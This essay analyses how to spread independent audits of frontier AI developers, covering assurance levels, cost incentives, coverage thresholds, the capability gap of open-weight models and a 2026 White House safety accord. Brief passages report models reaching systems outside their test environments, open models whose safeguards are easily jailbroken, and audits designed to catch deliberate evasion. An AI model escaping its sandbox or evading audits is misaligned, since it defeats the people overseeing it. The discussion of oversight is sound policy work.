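# How to Make Frontier AI Audits Widespread Across Developers and Countries

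## What a frontier AI audit is and why developers rarely seek one

A frontier AI audit is an independent check of a leading AI developer's safety and security claims and practices. The auditor assesses them against stated standards, using information the developer does not publish, such as internal risk assessments, training records, or versions of a model with the safeguards switched off. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the most capable ones, though laws define the term differently. Comparable checks are routine in other industries. Accountants examine the books of listed companies, and laboratories test electrical goods before shops sell them.

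*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the idea in detail and is the source of much of the vocabulary. It states that, as of December 2025, auditing in the paper's full sense "does not yet exist". The closest equivalents were a few early reviews, including one in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Participation was voluntary and came mostly from a few developers. In September 2026, safety claims still rested entirely on evaluations by developers or by assessors they had picked, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six large companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors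 by 31 December.

### How an audit differs from other checks

A model evaluation measures a property of a model, such as how often it writes working exploit code or whether it tends to deceive users. In a red-team exercise, skilled people attack a system as a criminal might, trying whatever looks promising instead of following a fixed list. Auditors use both. But an evaluator can assess a model very well without knowing how the company decides whether to release it, who could copy its weights (the trained parameters that make it run), or what other models the company uses internally.

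A management-system certificate has roughly the opposite gap. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a certifying body confirms that an organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own risks. A company can be certified without any outsider having tested whether its best model helps people build a weapon or whether an advertised safeguard works.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine models, computing hardware and governance, and to consider misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They want this breadth to avoid what they call abstraction errors, where the auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, a developer may guard its flagship product well while staff use a riskier model internally. Engineers may loosen a filter or add a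 tool soon after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when other software combines many small steps. A company with a well-defended public service may also store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could get the model without the safeguards.

### The four assurance levels

Auditing all of this in depth would take years, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale of how much confidence an audit can support. They describe the cost figures as loose and very uncertain estimates.

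| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few interviews | One system shows no glaring problem under standard tests | Deliberate concealment; other systems; gaps between paperwork and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
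| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the cases examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion; tampering with monitoring tools or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
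| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, hardware checks, several independent teams | The company complies, even on the assumption that it is trying hard to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while at AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests, checks that the model under examination is the one customers use, and bases the conclusion mainly on first-hand evidence. Auditors at these two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to catch fraud. Catching fraud takes AAL-3 or AAL-4, neither of which was feasible when the paper appeared. According to the paper, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

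They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. For illustration, they suggest defining a leader as any company that, within the past year, has produced a system within three months of the state of the art. AAL-1 matches the best of what assessors already do, so a developer can buy one today. The newest models are the least understood, and an auditor's mistake about them could do the most damage, which justifies spending more on auditing them. They acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

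This recommendation poses a problem for anyone designing incentives, because an AAL-1 audit suits a developer that is honest and perhaps careless. A developer that agrees only under pressure is more likely to have something to hide, and an AAL-1 auditor would probably not find it. An incentive that leads only to AAL-1 audits could therefore reach many companies and still produce weak evidence about the most worrying ones. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, and two are at AIUC, which works on AI insurance. These authors know the industry and would benefit if it grew.

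### The developer's decision

A developer under no obligation will accept an audit if it expects to gain more than it loses:

S + I + P + L > F + T + D + X + qB

The table below explains each term and applies it to a developer considering an AAL-2 audit. The fee is based on the estimate by Brundage and colleagues. All other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Term | Meaning | Assumed value |
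|---|---|---|
| S | Profit on sales that the developer would lose without an audit (here, one $4 million contract at a 30% margin) | $1.2 million |
| I | Insurance premiums saved | $0.2 million |
| P | Penalties avoided | $0 |
| L | Legal protection: the fall in expected claims against the developer | $0.3 million |
| F | Auditor's fee | $1.0 million |
| T | Staff time | $0.5 million |
| D | Profit lost to a later release | $0.7 million |
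| X | Exposure of secrets (a 1% chance of a leak costing $30 million) | $0.3 million |
| qB | Chance of a bad finding, q, times its cost, B (5% of $20 million) | $1.0 million |

The gains come to $1.7 million and the costs to $3.5 million, so the developer declines. The fee is less than a third of the costs. If a foundation paid all of it, the developer would still decline, because the remaining $2.5 million of costs would exceed the gains. With three contracts of the assumed size, S would rise to $3.6 million and the developer would accept. That fits the pattern of early participation if the developers who volunteer are the ones whose customers care most about safety.

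P is zero here because no audit duty yet binds the developer; the one in Illinois starts in 2028. A legal duty would raise P, a court's presumption of reasonable care would raise L, an insurer's discount would raise I, and a purchasing rule would raise S. Reducing the terms on the other side of the inequality helps as much. Secure rooms and devices for auditors reduce X. A chance to fix problems before publication, which Brundage and colleagues expect in practice, reduces B. A developer can also reduce q by choosing a lenient auditor, but customers who suspect this will give the result less weight, so S will fall too.

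Audit costs recur because an AAL-1 conclusion goes out of date quickly. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A developer that releases several models a year may have to pay much of the cost of an audit each time.

### When outsiders bear the harm

L is small because the developer counts only the damage it would have to pay for. Suppose the audit would uncover a weakness in time, and so cut the chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage to outsiders from 1% to 0.7%. Expected harm then falls by $6 million. Suppose also that the developer would end up paying for only 5% of such damage, because victims struggle to prove their case or because the damage exceeds what the company owns. The developer then counts 5% of the $6 million, which is the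 $0.3 million in the table, and leaves out the other $5.7 million.

For society as a whole, the audit costs at most $3.5 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm. It is worth doing even without counting the extra sales and cheaper insurance, which may come partly at the expense of rivals and insurers. Yet it still makes financial sense for the developer to refuse it. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and externalities are the standard argument for outside intervention.

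The argument depends on how much an audit lowers the chance of the accident. If it lowered the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent $2 million of expected harm at a cost of $3.5 million, and requiring it would waste money. There is little evidence on the size of the effect. Brundage and colleagues point out that government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems, which developers then addressed. So outside scrutiny does some good, but we can't estimate from these cases how much it lowers the chance of an accident.

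Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe AI risk as a market failure and give a formula for how an investor values an AI project:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the expected return, σ(X) the uncertainty of that return, and λ the investor's dislike of risk. E(X) covers only private returns unless someone adds the externalities. A more cautious investor has a higher λ and will pay more to avoid swings in the return, but still gives no weight to other people's losses. Greater caution among investors therefore does not close the gap by itself.

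Rivals also benefit from an audit that they did not pay for. Auditors who work with several developers carry lessons from one to another, and an accident at one company can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* lists these benefits ("positive externalities") as one of four reasons why that market falls short of its potential. The others are unequal information between buyers and sellers, uncertainty about where AI is heading, and failure to coordinate.

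### What is known about demand

There is little direct evidence on demand for audits. The main source is *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026 by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups. "External assurance" is a broader term than audit and includes independent testing and review of any AI system. The report concluded that demand for it does not reflect its value. Where demand exists, regulation, liability or market expectations drive it. Partnership on AI also warned against treating insurance as a ready way to increase demand, because insurers are waiting for much the same things as assurers, including reliable ways to measure risk.

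Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, lists five barriers from the report. Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI insurance, so the enthusiasm for a larger market needs some discounting, but the list itself is useful:

- Many organisations underestimate the risks of AI.
- Many do not know that independent assurance exists.
- Rules differ from place to place, so companies wait to see which will apply.
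- Developers fear for their secrets.
- Developers already have their own testing teams.

Most of these reasons correspond to terms in the inequality. Fear of exposing secrets is X, and unsettled rules keep P low. S stays low because customers who don't know about assurance won't ask for it. In-house teams matter in another way, because a developer that trusts its own testers expects to learn little from outsiders, even if its customers and the public may expect to learn a lot.

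Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* is based on consultations held online and in person through 2025, guided by a policy committee and a working group. The working group included people from Microsoft, Mastercard, the UK's AI Security Institute and assurance firms such as Eticas. The report therefore offers informed opinion, some of it from people who sell assurance.

Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports figures from a workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow, where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. When the organisers asked which actions looked most promising for raising demand, 46% of 76 respondents (35 people) chose legislation and 41% chose transparency measures such as incident reporting. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. The respondents were a small group,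 already interested enough in assurance to attend a workshop on it.

Pratt's account of weak demand is also mainly about deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and frontier developers may behave differently. Evidence from UK defence and security gives the account some support. In January 2026, researchers at Imperial College London and the Alan Turing Institute found that confusion over what assurers offer, barriers to sharing information, lack of funding and slow procurement all held back demand in that sector.

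### Whether markets will create the demand

There is a reasonable case that developers will seek audits voluntarily. Customers cannot easily tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims, so the careful developer has a reason to pay for proof. Customers then start to wonder about developers without such proof, which pushes the next most careful developer to get an audit, and so on until only companies with something to hide remain unaudited. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* lists several groups that could add to the pressure without waiting for legislation, including corporate buyers, insurers, and investors checking a company before a large loan. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*, covering a July 2025 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also gives reputation and customer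 trust as possible drivers of voluntary assurance.

Few people argue that market forces alone can protect society. Tomei and colleagues, who argue at length for markets, say they do not claim this. Brundage would prefer to combine private pressure with a federal law that imposes fines.

The process can stall at its first step, which requires customers to notice who lacks an audit. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Partnership on AI and Resaro, observes that a car dealer who refused to give a stopping distance would lose business at once, while an AI vendor who does the equivalent "loses nothing" because buyers have no common measure to demand. That could improve as standards mature.

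Better standards would do little to encourage audits of developers that sell little or nothing. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise offering products to outside users. For a company in that position, S is zero, and the gains in the worked example fall to at most $0.5 million. Government purchasing rules would not affect such a company either.

Some developers gain, at least for a while, from cutting corners. A delay costs them more in a race to release, and skimping on safety raises their risk of a bad finding. Both D and qB are therefore largest for the companies that most need an audit. Customers have limited power to discipline these companies, whose profits may be years away, and careful developers who pay for audits bear a cost that these competitors avoid. Practitioners who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the incentive was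 insufficient without regulation and liability, and one, who worked on audit certification, favoured widespread mandates. People who work in certification would profit from a mandate, but the inequality supports the same conclusion.

Market pressure can probably persuade developers with demanding customers to accept audits, and many of these developers are already half willing. Persuading a company with no customers requires leverage over something else it needs. Brundage's list includes two possible sources of leverage: investors' checks before they provide capital, and conditions on importing advanced chips.

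## Deciding which developers to cover

Any law, insurance discount or purchasing rule that encourages audits has to define which developers it covers. The danger depends on what a model can do and how carefully the company handles it, but outsiders cannot easily measure either. Lawmakers therefore mostly rely on proxies, such as the amount of computation used in training. Brundage and colleagues point out that every such threshold leads to burdensome audits of companies that pose little risk and weak or missing audits of companies that pose a lot.

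### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer whose model exceeds the threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

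The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower and has no revenue condition. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can try to show that a model above it does not.

A common rule of thumb shows what the factor of ten means in practice:

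C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D the number of tokens it learns from. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, with 55 billion active parameters. A model of that size passes 10^25 after about 30 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 300 trillion. Developers that disclosed their training data in 2025 generally reported tens of trillions of tokens at most. Reinforcement learning adds an unknown amount of compute. Still, Ergo is probably near or above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26, even though Amazon is one of the world's largest companies.

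Compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers because a developer knows before it starts training whether it will exceed the threshold. They can also apply before there is any product. California's law, for example, covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (Goodwin, 2025).

A compute threshold misses efficient models. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below 10^26 operations, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. The problem grows with time. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in about four and a half years. More developers will also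 be able to afford 10^26 operations, as Orrick notes in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so the threshold will also cover models that are no longer exceptional.

A developer can also deliberately stay below the threshold without losing much performance. It can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), or let a trained model compute for longer on each question. The second method requires no extra training, and Brundage and colleagues consider it increasingly important to performance.

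The EU figure appears still to apply in December 2026, but it is under pressure to change. The text of Article 51 on ai-act-law.eu sets the figure at 10^25 and requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In May the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus package, which postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* page marks passages that the package changed, so it is worth checking before relying on the figure.

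California has a slower mechanism. Each year from 2027, its technology department must advise on whether to change the definitions, but the legislature has to make any changes.

### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford an audit, and a revenue threshold exempts universities and start-ups, but it tracks risk poorly. A $500 million threshold would cover Amazon because of its retail revenue alone and miss a developer that had an extraordinarily capable model but no customers.

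Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding coverage by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, but the company could still finance an unaffiliated laboratory. The state laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up that begins selling in January and takes in $3 billion by December does not count as large until the following January. At the present pace of AI development, it could release several models in that time.

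A threshold based on research spending would work better for laboratories that sell nothing. A company that spends $1 billion a year on researchers and chips is a serious developer whether or not it has customers. The threshold would also count spending across the whole research programme, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

A spending threshold would miss developers that catch up at low cost, especially those that start from someone else's open weights. Companies could also stay under it by taking chips from an investor instead of cash, or by booking researchers as product staff. Many private companies publish no detailed accounts, so a regulator would need the power to demand them. Brundage and colleagues say that regulation is more commonly based on spending, compute or revenue than on capability, because such measures are predictable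 and easier to administer.

### Measured capability and distance behind the leader

A regulator could instead test models directly and cover any that reach a set level of capability, such as being able to carry out a cyberattack without human help. This would cover efficient and specialised models. A model trained on particular kinds of data can be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests, so Brundage and colleagues suggest there could be one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, and reaching any of them would be enough.

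Someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its results probably understate slightly what open-weight models can do, because it did not optimise its set-up for them. A developer that wants a low score could put much less effort into testing, or submit a weaker version of its model.

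A relative test, such as the one-year definition of "frontier" that Brundage and colleagues use, removes the need to choose a fixed level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Both definitions adjust automatically as models improve and apply regardless of how a developer achieved its results.

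Coverage rules based on how many months a developer trails the frontier can give odd results when the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of 8 points on its general capability index since January 2026, equivalent to four months. That implies progress of about 24 points a year. If progress slowed to 6 points a year, the same 8-point gap would equal 16 months, and the follower would drop out of coverage without becoming any less capable. A company's status would also depend on what its rivals released, which makes planning hard. And followers can look closer to the leader than they are, because the public frontier excludes the leader's unreleased models.

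### How far behind the followers are

The best data compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They are less useful for judging developers behind the frontier that also keep their weights private.

Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Mozilla, which advocates open models, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Barry uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, plus longer attacks on simulated company networks. *How far behind are open models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong, combines 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

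| Source | What it measures | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General capability, Amazon's Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
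| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Not dated | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 months (private) |

The cyber gap AISI reported in July was smaller than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held since then. The closed model in that comparison dates from June. Barry's figure is based on the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the two leading closed models at 171 and warned that some scores come from only a few tests.

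The larger gap on private benchmarks may mean that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests, or that questions from those tests leak into the training data. Either way, a one-year threshold covers the best open-weight models on every measure in the table.

A tighter line is much more sensitive to the choice of test. Brundage and colleagues suggest a three-month line for leaders. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, so Moonshot AI would be a leader and should have the deeper AAL-2 audit. On the cyber measures, the best open-weight models were at least four months behind, so they would miss the three-month line. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that Kimi had scored 55 on a different general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

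### Six groups of developers

Sorting developers into six groups, by what they need and who has power over them, helps in designing incentives. A developer can belong to more than one group.

- The leading few: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
- Large companies close behind, such as Amazon and Meta.
- Laboratories with no product or little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence.
- Small developers below the thresholds, including start-ups and public projects. One is the Swiss AI Initiative, whose Apertus model came from public supercomputers.
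- Developers based abroad, above all in China, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. "Abroad" here means outside the reach of American and European regulators, except where the developer does business there.
- Publishers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI.

Moonshot is also a Chinese developer, and Amazon publishes open weights. This overlap matters because each group a developer belongs to removes some sources of pressure on it. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within three days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model. A rule that applies only to Moonshot's own service would not affect the copies those organisations run.

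The table below applies each threshold to one developer from each group. For illustration, it sets the spending threshold at $1 billion and the capability threshold at the ability to match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, at cyberattacks. "Est." marks a judgement based on public information where the developer has disclosed no figure.

| Developer | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | $500 million revenue | Cyber capability line | Within a year of the leader | $1 billion a year on AI research |
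|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (leading few) | Yes (est.) | Yes (est.) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (est.) |
| Amazon (close behind) | Probably not for Ergo (est.) | Probably for Ergo (est.) | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes (est.) |
| Safe Superintelligence (no product) | Unknown | Unknown | No (est.) | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly (est.) |
| Swiss AI Initiative (small) | No (est.) | No (est.) | No (est.) | No (est.) | No (est.) | No (est.) |
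| DeepSeek (abroad) | No, as of October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | No for V4-Pro (est.) | Yes (est.) | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI (open-weight) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (est.) | Yes | Unknown |

Only Anthropic clearly meets both conditions of the American state laws. The one-year test covers four of the six companies. It doesn't help decide whether to cover Safe Superintelligence, because outsiders can't compare a model they have never seen. A spending test or California's wording about starting a training run are better options for that company, but both depend on a regulator being able to find out what is happening inside it.

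### Whether followers need audits as much as leaders

Dangerous abilities spread quickly. Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Within about five months, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also had strong cyberattack abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most simulated attempts.

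Fasano and colleagues published the analysis for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but parties with less at stake have found much the same. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open-weight models, and when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they tried again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar contrast in Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2.

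A follower's model can also be cheaper to misuse. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. If the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model or restore safeguards that users have removed.

Companies that trail the leading developers have also had less outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI engaged with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese system before its release. A first audit of one of these companies would probably uncover more than another review of a company that assessors already know.

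One reason to concentrate audits on leading developers is that they encounter new risks first. If an auditor finds a new danger there, everyone else has time to prepare. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models became widely available, which should have reduced the harm that GLM-5.3 could do. Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing frontier AI safety in specialised non-profits and government institutes. They also warn that a small start-up unable to manage even a basic audit might abandon its product.

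These are good reasons to audit leaders more deeply, but weaker reasons to leave followers out. An audit of Anthropic may reveal a new danger without showing whether Z.ai has guarded against it. There is also little time to audit the leaders first, because an AAL-2 audit takes months and the best open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind on most measures. By the time auditors finished with the leaders, the followers could have released models with the same abilities.

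Exempting small developers makes sense when they are also far from the frontier, like the Swiss AI Initiative. It makes much less sense for a small company whose model is close to the frontier, since low revenue does not make the model safer. The state laws exempt both kinds of developer from their heavier duties.

An audit scheme could cover any developer that meets one of several tests, such as being within a year of the leader or spending $1 billion a year on AI research, and quickly exempt those that turn out to pose little risk. Brundage and colleagues raise the idea of such exemptions but note that granting them requires regulators with technical knowledge. Insurers and corporate buyers have an advantage here because they can revise a threshold whenever a policy or contract comes up for renewal.

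## Starting with voluntary commitments

A pledge covers whoever signs it, so it doesn't need a threshold. Developers can also sign one before any legislature acts. Its main weakness is that the developers most in need of an audit are free not to sign. The leading current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

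### Why a company might keep a promise it could break

In the earlier worked example, an AAL-2 audit cost the developer $1.8 million more than it gained, so the developer declined. Suppose the developer had publicly promised the audit, and that being caught breaking the promise would cost it $10 million in lost customers, staff and goodwill. It would go ahead with the audit if it thought the chance of being caught was above 18%. If the promise is so vague that nobody can tell whether the developer broke it, that chance is close to zero. These figures, like those in the next paragraph, are illustrative.

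A company may also keep its commitment because breaking it could lead to a strict law. Suppose one broken commitment raises the chance of such a law by 5 percentage points, and the law would cost each of six signers $20 million. The company that breaks its commitment has an expected loss of $1 million, which is less than the $1.8 million it saves. The other five have a combined expected loss of $5 million, so they have good reason to pressure it. But they could also protect themselves by agreeing on an audit that everyone can pass. The threat of a law also works only while legislators seem ready to pass one.

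### What the six companies promised

The accord is less than 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the clearest account of its four commitments. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems;
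- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the pledge, which Meta's chief executive had drafted and which was agreed over lunch. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. More than 30 people attended the lunch, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), so most of the guests did not sign. Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reported that those who did not sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft and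 Jeff Bezos of Amazon, whose companies are among the largest in the field.

The companies were also already doing some of what they promised or had previously committed to it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. The table shows the dates Stan listed and the main points they leave unsettled.

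| Date | What each company agreed to do | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | What authority the team has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the standards must contain |
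| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Whether anyone outside the company learns the result |

### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define a qualified auditor or specify how independent one must be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. One developer might hire a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, or that helped design the controls it is reviewing. Because the accord includes the words "or evaluator", a company could arguably comply by paying for an evaluation of one model instead of an audit.

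The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but have until the end of January to adopt minimum standards, so an auditor may sign a contract before anyone has settled what it will check. The standards are internal too, so a company could adopt weak ones and receive a truthful report that it met them. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to controls around "critical areas", but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that nobody has defined that phrase.

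The commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit. Even an AAL-1 audit takes weeks to a few months, so a board committee that meets by 31 January will probably have few or no external audit findings to review. The auditor's report goes to that committee, and the commitments do not require the company to show it to customers, the public or the government.

The auditors who make these criticisms sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which provides the kind of accredited assurance the article recommends. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect the public and would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Strict rules on who may audit would help established firms by keeping newcomers out.

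Still, anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the commitments, and people with nothing to sell have similar worries. Two weeks before the accord, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

### The case for accepting a weak pledge now

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will all have auditors within 93 days of signing. Illinois's audit requirement, by comparison, starts in 2028.

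International agreement looks even slower. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, signed a declaration calling for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. The declaration set no rules itself, and New Vision reported that the United States, the UK, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

A pledge can also establish a practice that legislators later require. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text allows for the four steps to become law. Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks, have already gone from voluntary to required. They began as company policies, became the subject of an international pledge in 2024, and are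 now compulsory for large frontier developers in California.

That argument is weaker if the pledge replaces the law. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" on AI, and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders did warn companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. If it recommends no legislation, the signers will have less to fear if they break their word, at least at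 the federal level.

American consumer-protection law gives voluntary commitments some backing. It forbids companies to deceive customers, so a developer that advertises an audit it never had takes a legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) normally enforces that rule, but Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Even if enforced, the rule would do little about a company that hires a weak auditor and describes the work accurately.

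Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but also argued that companies could not ignore such codes while calls for regulation were growing. Both points seem about right, and the accord is worth having if someone uses the next few months to tighten it.

### What happened after Seoul

An earlier pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, gives some idea of what to expect. Sixteen companies signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. All six signers of the White House accord are among those 20, so the accord brought in no developer new to safety pledges. Amazon and Microsoft signed in Seoul too.

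The Seoul list was unusually international. It included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did not sign in Seoul. Chinese developers have also made commitments at home.

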